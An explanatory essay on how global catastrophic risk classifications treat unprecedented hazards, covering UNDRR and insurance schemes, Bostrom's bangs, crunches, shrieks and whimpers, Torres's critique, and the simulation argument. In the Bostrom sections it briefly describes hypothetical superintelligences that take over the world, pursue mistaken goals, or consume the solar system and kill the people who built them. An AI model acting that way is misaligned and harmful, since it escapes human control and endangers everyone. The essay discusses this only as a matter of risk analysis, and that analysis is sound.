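# How classifications of global catastrophic risk treat unprecedented hazards such as superintelligence, nanotechnology and simulation shutdown

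## What risk classifications do, and the two questions of precedent and reach

A classification of global catastrophic risk sorts hazards that could harm the whole world, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics and nuclear war, into classes. Academic researchers, insurers, governments and United Nations bodies draw up these classifications for different reasons and by different rules. Most of the hazards they list have happened before at some scale, but a few never have, and these are the hardest to classify.

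A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The usual fear is that it would be flawed and pursue goals its makers did not intend. Molecular nanotechnology means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. One philosophical hypothesis holds that we live in a computer simulation, and simulation shutdown is the end of the world that would follow if it were turned off. The insurers' nearest equivalent to superintelligence is computer failure, in which many computers break down at once because of an attack or accident.

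### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

Disaster researchers separate the thing that does the harm from whatever it harms. The definition in UNDRR's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, takes in any process, phenomenon or human activity that may hurt people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. Exposure, in UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), is the situation of the people, housing and infrastructure that lie in the hazard's path. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* attributes it to physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. Risk comes from all of these together, and the common shorthand is a product:

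Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Because the formula multiplies its factors, the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the formula to human extinction, writing that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". In their everyday example, an earthquake becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone and would give way at that magnitude. They complain, fairly, that researchers on extinction mostly collect hazards and neglect vulnerability and exposure, so many "lists of risks" are really lists of hazards.

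A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does serious damage to human well-being worldwide. How serious the damage must be is a matter of definition. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page from the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, excludes an event that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, but includes one that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes unharmed. The institute considered a precise threshold between the two unnecessary.

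Others have proposed much higher thresholds. According to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), the Global Challenges Foundation suggested 10% of the world's population in 2016, and Kemp and colleagues proposed 25% in 2022. With about eight billion people alive, 10% means about 800 million deaths, eighty times the institute's figure.

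An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, explains that an existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes because it prevents recovery. A plague that killed half of humanity but left the other half able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

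### What a classification is for

Risk classifications help researchers find gaps and set priorities. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) break catastrophes into components so that researchers can see where several catastrophes would involve the same weak point, and which areas nobody has studied. The Future of Humanity Institute points out that attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so someone has to compare hazards.

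Such comparisons easily go wrong when the classes differ. Sundaram and Mani describe a dispute over volcanic risk in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani responded with a figure as high as 1 in 6, but for the recurrence of a civilization-threatening eruption. At least part of the gap exists because the two estimates are for different events.

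Insurers classify hazards to work out which ones they can charge a premium for. Governments do it to assign responsibility, so a hazard that fits no class is likely to have no one responsible for it. International law mostly deals with hazards one at a time, so the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention covers even a small attack with a biological weapon, whether or not it could grow into a global catastrophe. For catastrophes that have never happened, Sundaram and Mani find it almost impossible to say who would be responsible.

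Classifications also give people a common vocabulary for hazards. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (UNDRR and International Science Council, 2025) describes how people in the Maldives used the UN hazard list to match local names for hazards with international ones, and then to decide which hazards needed further analysis.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that the best way to categorize risks depends partly on the purpose. A scheme that helps a researcher may be useless to an underwriter.

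Whatever a classification's purpose, its classes should not overlap and should together cover every hazard. Overlap leads to double counting, or to two agencies each leaving the work to the other. If the classes leave gaps, some hazards are overlooked.

Existing schemes often fail the first requirement. UNDRR concedes that tsunamis are difficult to categorize, because they are triggered by undersea earthquakes but flood the coast. Its "environmental" hazards may include chemical and biological ones, which also have their own classes. Even basic terms are used inconsistently. Sundaram and Mani first describe existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, then adopt a working definition on which a global catastrophe is by nature less severe than an existential one. Extinction therefore belongs to both classes under the first description, but only to the existential class under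 the second.

Full coverage is harder still, because a list can't include hazards that nobody has thought of. The UN list narrows a "potentially infinite scope" with three conditions: a hazard must be able to affect a community, have measurable extent in space and time, and be something people can prepare for and respond to. The 2025 edition also has an open numbering system, which leaves room for additions.

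The other solution is a catch-all category. Ord gives his, "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, the same as for engineered pandemics. A catch-all easily meets the formal requirement, but planners can't use it to decide what to prepare for.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

Much of the sorting in these schemes depends on two questions, often unstated: whether anything like the hazard has happened before, and whether it could be global. Both are implicit in the publisher's description of Bostrom and Cirkovic's essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), according to which wars and plagues have brought death on a global scale more than once, and technology is now adding "dangers of a new kind". Each question is ambiguous, and a hazard's classification can change with the interpretation.

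A hazard is unprecedented in kind if no event with this cause or mechanism has ever occurred. Superintelligence and simulation shutdown are clear cases.

A hazard is unprecedented in scale if events of its kind have occurred, but never one so large. This is much more common than being unprecedented in kind. "Most disasters that could happen have not yet happened", according to PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, because the most intense events are the rarest and historical records are short. Modellers fill in the large earthquakes or floods missing from the record by generating thousands or tens of thousands of artificial events with the same statistical properties as the recorded ones. This method cannot work for a hazard that is unprecedented in kind, because there are no recorded events to start from.

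The last sense is the one insurers use. A hazard may lack a loss record, meaning a history of past claims or damage from which to estimate future losses, even though the event itself is familiar. Blong (2021), in *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, discusses the geomagnetic storm of 1859, the Carrington event, and estimates that storms of that size occur once in 100 to 200 years on average. Such a storm therefore has a precedent in both kind and scale. But exposure to the hazard has changed. There were no satellites or power grids in 1859, so the damage that year is a poor guide to what the same storm would do now.

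Zhou, Petratos and Sandberg (2018), in *Cyber Insurance*, use older terms for what an insurer can and cannot know. Following the economist Frank Knight, they speak of risk when the insurer can measure the probabilities and uncertainty when it cannot. They add ignorance, for when it cannot even list the possible outcomes. These terms match the senses of "unprecedented" only loosely. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 was a foreseeable event of a familiar kind, but by their account nobody foresaw the chain of failures that followed.

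### Two senses of "global"

In the first sense, a hazard is global because it harms everyone, or nearly everyone, directly, without needing commercial, financial or computer links to spread the harm. Blong's example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815. The eruption would last less than a week and strike a limited area, but the sulphur dioxide it threw into the upper atmosphere would cool half or more of the earth's surface for three to five years.

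In the second sense, a hazard is global because one cause produces losses everywhere at once. Insurers call this accumulation. An insurer stays solvent because most of its customers do not claim in the same year, and a cause that makes them all claim together removes that protection. Distance normally keeps losses separate, since a flood in one country does not make fire damage in another more likely. Zhou and colleagues note that computer networks have few natural boundaries of that sort. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in 2017 the Russian government released NotPetya, a data-destroying program that infected hundreds of organizations in dozens of countries. The Geneva Association (2023) cites a far larger scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which an attack on a financial payment system costs the world economy 3.5 trillion dollars.

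A hazard can have global reach in one of these senses but not in another. NotPetya did damage across the world in 2017, but most people alive then never noticed it. Simulation shutdown would affect everyone but lead to no insurance claims, since no one would survive to file them.

### The four cells

The two questions can be combined into a grid. In the version below, "precedented" means that a hazard of the same kind has occurred before, and "global" means that the harm reaches nearly everyone directly.

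| | Not global | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Precedented** | A hurricane such as Katrina in 2005 | An eruption such as Tambora in 1815 |
| **Unprecedented** | An accident in one factory with molecular machines that cannot copy themselves | A flawed superintelligence |

Katrina belongs in the first cell because it struck one region of one country, even though it was the largest insured loss in history as of 2016, at about 81 billion dollars by the reinsurer's figures that Blong quotes. Tambora has already erupted, and another eruption like it would cool much of the world. The factory accident is contrived, since the machines do not exist, but it fits its cell because something wholly new can still hurt only the people nearby. Catastrophe researchers have little reason to care about that cell, though an insurer who covers factories has some. A flawed superintelligence has no precedent, and those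 who fear it expect it to affect everybody.

Pandemics are a good test of how firmly a hazard can be classified as precedented or unprecedented. Any natural pandemic has a precedent in kind, but whether it has one in scale depends on how many people it kills. The influenza of 1918 killed at most 100 million people, which Sundaram and Mani calculate was 5.4% of the population at the time, so a pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would far exceed it. Whether it would also exceed the Black Death is less clear. Sundaram and Mani say the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, which looks too high; estimates of that size are more usual for Europe alone. Kemp and colleagues chose their 25% threshold to mark off catastrophes without historical precedent, and they thought 10% might fit the Black Death. Whether such a pandemic counts as unprecedented in scale therefore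 depends on a disputed estimate of medieval deaths.

The answer changes again if the question is about the loss record. An insurer can learn little from deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic about what closed restaurants and cancelled flights would cost today. Covid-19 is almost the only precedent for those losses.

An engineered pathogen raises a different difficulty. Nobody has shown that one ever caused a pandemic, so such an event would be new in kind if hazards are classified by origin. But it would spread from person to person, and a scheme that classifies hazards by mechanism would place it among the oldest kinds of disaster. There is no natural way to divide hazards into kinds, so whoever draws up the scheme has to choose one.

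Whether a hazard has a precedent also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the count that Sundaram and Mani use, or as many as 20 million on upper estimates. That is far below a threshold of 10% of humanity. Whether it meets the Future of Humanity Institute's threshold of 10 million deaths depends on the estimate used. It clearly qualifies under Blong's definition, which also accepts economic losses of several trillion dollars. Blong finds five global catastrophes since 1900 (two world wars, the 1918 influenza, the depression of the 1930s and Covid-19), or roughly one every 25 years. None of the five killed a tenth of humanity, so under the 10% threshold none would count as a precedent.

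The grid of precedent and reach is a tool for comparing schemes, and few schemes state it themselves. The UN list sorts hazards by subject matter into eight types, from geological to societal. Tähtinen and colleagues also used subject matter in 2024 when they sorted 153 possible crises into six categories, including political, economic and technological, which Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* summarizes in a survey of such lists. Bostrom comes closer to the question of reach, classifying harms by how many people they affect and how badly. Zhou and colleagues come closer to the question of precedent. When a scheme groups hazards from different cells of the grid, or separates hazards that share a cell, it is using some other rule, which is worth identifying.

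## Bostrom's classification of existential risks

Nick Bostrom classifies catastrophes by the condition in which they would leave humanity, and only then gives causes as examples. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) starts with a grid that covers every kind of misfortune, including a stolen car, and then divides its worst cell into four classes.

### The grid and its last cell

The grid's two dimensions are scope, the number of people a risk would affect, and intensity, how badly it would affect each of them. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension but leaves it off the diagram.

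| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| **Local** | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

"Global" here means the whole of humankind and its successors. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, whereas a terminal harm kills or permanently cripples them. A lifetime prison sentence is therefore terminal for the prisoner. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

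Bostrom classifies existential risks as global in scope and terminal in intensity. He defines them as risks whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects to a scheme that keeps genocide out of this cell. People who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, and the chapter argues that this already fits Bostrom's words about humanity's potential. The objection is right that much depends on "potential", which Bostrom applies to the species and not to particular peoples. But it confuses what the perpetrators want with what they achieve. Genocides have destroyed whole peoples while the rest of humanity continued, and that is the difference between the two rows. A regime that did the same everywhere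 and permanently would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition too.

Nothing in the last cell has ever happened to humanity. Bostrom thinks that, apart from a large asteroid or comet impact, there was probably no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. He dates the first man-made one to the first test of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it because in his usage a risk needs only some probability given what people know at the time. This broad usage also includes hazards that nobody has shown to be possible, such as simulation shutdown.

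### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom treats these risks separately mainly because nobody can manage them by trial and error. People learned to cope with dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes by suffering them many times and adjusting, but there would be no second attempt after an existential catastrophe. Governments would have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong, using institutions and moral habits that developed in response to other dangers. Bostrom also suspects that our fear of these risks is badly calibrated, since we have never witnessed such a disaster.

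Bostrom's argument against trial and error is hard to dispute for existential catastrophes themselves, but it is weaker for the hazards that cause them, because some of these also occur on smaller scales. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that impacts by smaller meteors help to quantify the chance of a species-destroying one. He uses an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the earth about once in half a million years. An extinction-level impact would be unprecedented in scale for human beings, but astronomers can still learn about it from craters and smaller collisions. There is no such evidence for a hazard that is unprecedented in kind. Bostrom ends the footnote by writing, "For most of the serious existential risks, there is no precedent", and his argument applies fully to those risks.

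### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". He defines them using the idea of posthumanity, by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer than we do and have much greater mental and physical capacities.

In a **bang**, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a **crunch**, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. This could happen if civilization collapsed after using up the easily extracted coal, oil and metals that survivors would need to rebuild, or if a world government permanently stopped technological progress.

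A **shriek** is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples is a human mind, copied onto a computer, that makes itself superhumanly intelligent and then shapes the world to its own preferences. In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, perhaps because evolution favours beings that have no use for them. Bostrom also counts destruction by hostile aliens as a whimper, because a civilization spread across galaxies would take a long time to conquer.

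Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity, which ties the scheme to a particular view of humanity's purpose. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. For example, Bostrom's crunches include technological arrest, in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. The scheme would class a million years of contented life at today's level of technology as an existential disaster, but readers who do not share Bostrom's hopes for posthumanity have little reason to agree.

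Bostrom thinks a crunch is much less likely than a bang, and he assigns shrieks a substantial probability. He gives a long list only for bangs, ranked roughly by how likely each is to cause extinction. He presents this order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. The table lists the closest historical precedent for each bang.

| Rank | Bang | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | None |
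| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | The atomic bombs of 1945, but no war between two nuclear powers' full arsenals |
| 3 | Simulation shutdown | None |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | None |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | A modified mousepox virus, deadly to mice but not to people |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | None |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Unknown |
| 8 | Physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the planet | None |
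| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Many pandemics |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The impact linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Possibly the planet Venus |

The hazards with the best-documented precedents are near the bottom of Bostrom's list. He argues that humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so these hazards seem unlikely to kill off our species in the next century or two. The same argument does not apply to new technologies. He also cautions that observers will always find themselves on a planet that escaped sterilization, however often natural disasters sterilize planets, so humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety from natural hazards than it looks.

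Bostrom gives a probability only for all existential risks together, not for individual bangs. He considers any estimate below 25% misguided and calls this his subjective opinion. His ranking of the bangs should also be treated as opinion, because he had no data that could place nanotechnology above nuclear war and does not claim otherwise.

The seventh entry is a catch-all, and each of the other three classes has one too. Bostrom ranks "something unforeseen" above disease and asteroids among the bangs, which is a strong claim to make about unidentified hazards. Still, sorting by outcome has the advantage that an unknown hazard that suddenly kills everyone is a bang whatever its cause, whereas a scheme based on causes has no proper place for a cause that nobody has thought of.

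Bostrom keeps the catch-all separate from hazards that he has considered and rejected. He leaves out supervolcanoes, solar flares, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and several others because they seem too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He classifies hazards by outcome but decides which ones to list by estimating their probability, which is why the list includes simulation shutdown but not supervolcanoes.

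### One cause in two classes

Superintelligence appears among both the bangs and the shrieks. In the bang, its goals lead it to annihilate humankind. In Bostrom's example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, listed as "flawed superintelligence", it takes over the world and carries out goals that its makers gave it by mistake. The programming error may be the same in both cases, but Bostrom classifies them separately because their outcomes differ.

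In a footnote, Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that does nothing worse than hold humanity back forever. He doubts whether this could be a whimper. He writes that the machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, since otherwise the result would be a shriek. "Whimper" is probably a slip for "crunch", because the footnote belongs to the catch-all for crunches, and a whimper requires a posthuman civilization, which such a limited machine would not be. If that reading is right, superintelligence could fall into three of the four classes.

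Any scheme that classifies hazards by outcome will put a hazard in several classes if it can lead to several outcomes. Superintelligence therefore appears in more than one of Bostrom's classes. He lists nuclear war as a bang but admits that people might survive one, and if they never rebuilt, the war would have caused a crunch. An oppressive world government is a crunch if it prevents posthumanity and a shriek if it rules a posthuman world.

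The repetition does no harm to the arithmetic. Each history has only one ending, so the chances simply add up:

P(existential catastrophe from superintelligence) = P(bang) + P(crunch) + P(shriek) + P(whimper)

where each term on the right covers only the histories that begin with a superintelligence. It is more of a nuisance to anyone who wants to divide up the work of prevention. Researchers who try to give a superintelligence the right goals are working against the bang and the shriek at once, and knowing which class a failure would fall into does not help them prevent it.

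### The revisions of 2008 and 2013

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković enlarged the grid in their introduction to the 2008 essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They added a column for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair or a global warming of 0.001 °C, and a row for trans-generational risks, which affect every generation that could come to exist. They also narrowed "global" to mean a large part of the present population. They moved existential risks up to the cell for trans-generational, terminal harm. Global catastrophic risks covered that cell and three others, since they could be global or trans-generational in scope and endurable or terminal in severity.

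The last cell of the 2002 scheme contained nothing that had ever happened to humanity. The larger region in the 2008 scheme includes both superintelligence and past events that historians and epidemiologists can study. Bostrom and Ćirković place the 1918 influenza there, and write that global catastrophes have occurred many times, with the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion and the two world wars among their examples.

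The book groups its chapters by cause instead of outcome, in three parts: risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Artificial intelligence has one chapter, under unintended consequences, and nanotechnology has one, under hostile acts. There is no chapter on simulation shutdown. Sorting by cause stopped hazards from being placed twice, but the editors admit that their allocation is "often fairly arbitrary". They put pandemics under unintended consequences because travel and trade spread disease, although most pathogens arise in nature. Nanotechnology could have gone in either of the last two parts, because Bostrom's 2002 list includes both deliberate and accidental nanotechnology disasters.

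The book also has a chapter on supervolcanoes. This does not in itself contradict Bostrom's exclusion of volcanoes in 2002, since the book covers lesser catastrophes as well as existential ones, but the evidence in the chapter weakens the case for that exclusion. Bostrom and Ćirković report that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 75,000 years ago, cooled the land by 5 to 15 °C, and that by some estimates the human population fell to about 4,000. They call it perhaps the worst disaster ever to befall the species. Archaeologists have since disputed the population crash, but if it happened, the hazard Bostrom had dismissed came closer to ending humanity than any other on record. Toby Ord later did include volcanoes in his estimates of existential risk.

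In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the four classes. He defined the new ones in relation to technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable levels.

| Class of 2002 | Nearest class of 2013 | Meaning of the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
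| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them |

The 2013 classes cover some cases that the 2002 classes missed. If birth rates fell for centuries until the last people died, this would not have been a bang under the 2002 definitions, because it was not sudden, or a crunch, because human life did not continue. The other two classes required posthumanity. Under the 2013 definitions, it is human extinction. A flourishing posthuman civilization that suddenly lost everything worth having, but did not die out, also had no class in 2002, because a whimper had to be gradual. It now counts as subsequent ruination. Because the 2013 classes follow the order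 of a possible history, it is much easier to check that they cover every case.

Bostrom also dropped the requirement that people become posthuman. He still assumed that humanity loses something enormous if it never reaches the limits of technology, so a million contented years at today's level of technology would remain a catastrophe, now classed as permanent stagnation. Superintelligence still belongs to more than one class because it could cause either extinction or a flawed realization.

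### Torres's criticism of the grid

The philosopher Émile Torres criticized the 2008 grid in two essays. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Torres points out that the grid's vertical axis mixes space with time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people a harm affects at one moment, while "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts. A survivable mutation in one person's sperm or egg cells can pass down to descendants indefinitely, but the grid has no place for a harm that is both personal and trans-generational.

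*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) classifies risks separately by space (personal, local or global), time (generational or trans-generational) and intensity (endurable or terminal), which makes twelve combinations. Superstorm Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, was local, generational and endurable. The volcanic winter after the Toba eruption was global, generational and endurable. Simulation shutdown and all-out nuclear war are both global, trans-generational and terminal. A permanent world tyranny is also global and trans-generational, but it is endurable.

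The point about space and time is correct, as the mutation example proves. It is less clear that the revision matters for catastrophes, because it mostly adds cells for personal and local harms. It also has difficulty classifying ageing, which kills almost everyone who does not die of something else first. Bostrom and Ćirković put ageing in the cell for global, terminal harm, with a question mark. Torres calls it generational because individuals grow old and die but the population does not. Yet Torres's test for the time dimension is how many people a risk affects over time, and ageing affects every generation. To keep ageing out of the worst cell, Torres has to stop counting people at the global level and instead consider whether the lineage survives.

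Torres's other complaints are about wording. Torres argues that "imperceptible" should not stand beside "endurable", because a barely noticeable harm is one kind of endurable harm. That is true in ordinary English, but Bostrom and Ćirković define an endurable harm as one that causes significant damage, which excludes the loss of a hair. The "imperceptible" column also keeps trivial harms of global scope from counting as global catastrophic risks. Torres removes it and counts every risk of global scope as a global catastrophic risk, so a warming of 0.001 °C would qualify.

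Torres also objects that "terminal" covers disasters that people survive, and restricts the word to death and extinction. This definition is clearer, but existential risks no longer correspond to a single cell. They include everything global, trans-generational and terminal, plus any endurable disasters that someone judges to be bad enough. Bostrom had already made a simpler fix in 2013 by changing "terminal" to "crushing".

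A story in the first essay poses a harder problem for Bostrom. Someone copies the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer. The copy multiplies, and its descendants make themselves superintelligent, exterminate humanity, colonize space and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has not died out, since the machines are intelligent and came from Earth, and it has arguably fulfilled its potential. Torres concludes that no existential catastrophe has occurred under Bostrom's 2002 definition.

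The same difficulty affects Bostrom's fourth bang. A superintelligence that kills everyone leaves at least one intelligent thing behind, so the case is a bang only if the machine does not count as intelligent life. If it does count, the case can only be a shriek, and whether it is one depends on how desirable the machine's future is. Bostrom observes that a desirable future might have to include as many as possible of the people now alive, which would make Torres's story a shriek however happy the machines are. But he calls this a loaded assumption and leaves the question open.

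Torres's solution is to define the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. This gives the verdict Torres wants, but it builds the disputed value into the definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether a more purely descriptive definition is possible. Human extinction is the obvious candidate, but Torres also has a counterexample to that: if our descendants evolved over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, and few people would call it a catastrophe.

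## Simulation shutdown as an entry on a risk list

Bostrom ranked simulation shutdown third among the bangs, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence. The entry rests entirely on a philosophical argument, and no observation suggests that we live in a simulation. Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) appeared a year after the risk list, but the list could cite it because, according to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, a draft had already circulated for a couple of years.

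### The simulation argument

Bostrom's argument begins with an estimate that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second, enough to simulate that history a million times a second even at the upper estimate. A civilization with such computers could create far more simulated people than ever lived in its real past. Bostrom calls these simulations of human history "ancestor simulations". He uses "posthuman" for a civilization that has acquired most of the technology that physical laws allow.

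He concludes that at least one of three statements must be true:

- Almost no civilization at our level becomes posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reason is a short formula:

F = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1)

F is the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. A fraction p of all civilizations become posthuman, and a fraction i of those are interested in ancestor simulations and run an average of N each. The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilization's one real history.

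If one civilization in 100 becomes posthuman, one in 100 of those is interested, and each interested civilization runs a million simulations, then p × i × N is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and F is 100/101, or about 99%. With the same N, F falls below 1% only if p × i is smaller than about one in 100 million. N could be far larger than a million, so F is close to 1 unless p or i is almost zero.

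*A patch for the simulation argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) repaired a mistake in the formula, which assumes that civilizations that run simulations have about as many people in their past as those that don't. Suppose 99 civilizations in 100 have 100 billion people each and run 1,000 simulations of their past, while the hundredth lasts so long that it has 10^17 people and runs none. The formula would put 99.9% of all people in simulations, but the correct share is only about 9%. One of the paper's two patches assumes that the period before the posthuman stage does not differ vastly in length between civilizations. That seems reasonable, though we know of only one civilization.

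F is the fraction of people who live in simulations, but a risk list requires the probability that we do. Bostrom derives this probability from the fraction using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing we know makes us more or less likely than the others to be among them, we should assign probability x to living in one ourselves. He compares this to a genetic sequence that x% of the population carry without any outward sign. Anyone who has not been tested should put their own chance of carrying it at x%.

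This does not make it likely that we live in a simulation, because one of the other two statements may be true instead. Bostrom suggests dividing our belief roughly evenly among the three, which gives simulation about a one-in-three chance.

If we do live in a simulation, whoever runs it can presumably stop it. The 2003 paper gives one reason to expect this. A posthuman civilization inside a simulation would need enormous computing power, all of which the simulators would have to supply, so they might end the program just as we were about to become posthuman. The risk is a product:

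P(shutdown) = P(we live in a simulation) × P(shutdown, if we do)

If the first factor is one third and the chance of a shutdown this century is 1%, the combined probability is about 1 in 300. But the 1% is invented, as any other figure would be. Bostrom gives an argument for the first factor but only a conjecture about costs for the second.

Bostrom expected readers to find it frivolous to list simulation shutdown next to nuclear war. He answered that, until someone refuted the simulation argument, "it would be intellectually dishonest to neglect to mention simulation-shutdown". This is a good reason to mention the hazard, but it does not justify ranking it above engineered pathogens.

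### Objections to the argument

The indifference principle needs a reference class, the group of observers among whom we might find ourselves. Saad's (2023) report for the Sentience Institute, *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests conscious beings of roughly human-level intelligence, but admits that it is unclear what makes an observer "like us". Simulated minds outside the class are not counted. Bostrom argues that the minds need not be identical to ours, so long as nothing in our own experience bears on whether we live in a simulation.

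He also asks us to imagine the simulated share of all people rising from 98% towards 100%. At 100% everyone can be certain of living in a simulation, so it seems natural for belief to rise in step with the share. *Against Self-Location* (2024) answers a similar argument from certainty. Certainty in the extreme case may come from an impersonal fact about which experiences simulations can contain, and such a fact doesn't determine how to divide belief in less extreme cases. This removes one reason to accept the principle, but the genetic example is harder to dismiss.

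A separate objection is that simulated people might not be conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer would have experiences if it copied the workings of a brain in enough detail, such as down to individual synapses. If he is wrong, we cannot be simulated people, because we have experiences. Saad gives a probability of only about 60% that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, even if technological progress continues through the next century. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, consider the possibility that simulating consciousness is feasible but would take a lot of resources. Simulators with no use for consciousness would then leave it out, and being conscious would be evidence of not being simulated.

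The last objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. Everything we know about computing power comes from the world we observe, and if that world is a simulation, we may be unable to learn anything about the world outside from its physics. Turchin and colleagues answer with a dream in which an apparently all-knowing alien tells you that you are dreaming. You are dreaming either way, because the alien is either real and right or part of your dream. Saad points to pilots and mountaineers who suspect that they are short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning, so if they are right, the reasoning behind their suspicion is unreliable, but they would still be foolish to ignore it.

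These replies defend the conclusion that we may live in a simulation, but they are much less help in judging the risk of shutdown. If we can't treat the observed world as a guide to the one outside, we have no way to estimate the simulators' resources or motives.

One can also accept that a simulation might be shut down but deny that this would harm its inhabitants. In *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller argues that ending a simulation does not in general end its inhabitants' experience, because what a person experiences next does not depend on any one machine. This conclusion follows only from Müller's own theory of what is real, which few people hold.

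### What might end a simulation

Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if simulated people run ancestor simulations, and the people in those do the same, the demand for computing power on the one real computer grows without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a program that behaves like this. Greene thinks simulators doing historical research might well terminate the simulation too, since tampering with the inhabitants' computers or curiosity to prevent this would spoil the experiment.

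Greene's main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past life. To prevent nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Greene gives a value of 1 to running it in the real world, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to leaving it alone. If q is the probability that she is in a simulation, given that she runs the program, the expected value of running it is

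(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

If the simulated Margarets decide as she does, q is almost 1 and the value is almost −1, so she should not run the program. This calculation treats her choice as evidence about whether she is in a simulation. Some decision theorists count only what a choice causes. They find no stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it, and safer the surer she is that she won't.

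If Margaret refrains for reasons that the real Margaret would share, then nobody has run the program and she must be in the real world. Greene tentatively extends this to whole civilizations. If they generally understood the danger of shutdown and acted on it, we would probably not be exposed to it, which is odd for an entry on a risk list. Turchin and colleagues reply that the reasoning works best when simulators resemble the people they simulate, and that in a large enough universe some aliens would take the risk anyway.

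Greene also warns against experiments to test whether we live in a simulation, such as one physicists have proposed that would look for traces of a grid-like space in high-energy cosmic rays. He compares them to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A negative result would prove little, and a positive one might make the simulation useless for research and lead its owners to end it.

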